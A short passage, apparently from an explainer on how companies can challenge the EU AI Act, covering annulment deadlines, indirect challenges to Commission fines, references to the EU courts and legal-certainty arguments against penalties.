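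Companies also have few ways to ask for annulment. A direct action against an EU act must normally begin within about two months of publication, and that period ended for the original AI Act in October 2024. A private company would also have had to show that the Act affected it individually, which is almost impossible for a law written in general terms. Companies can still challenge a provision indirectly, by arguing that it is invalid when they contest a Commission fine or designation based on it. In a national case, a company can ask the judge to refer the question to the EU courts, which alone can declare an EU act invalid.

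Legal certainty is more likely to help companies contest penalties. A lender that lost the argument about whether its scorecard infers might still persuade a court that fining it for the period before the ruling would be unfair.
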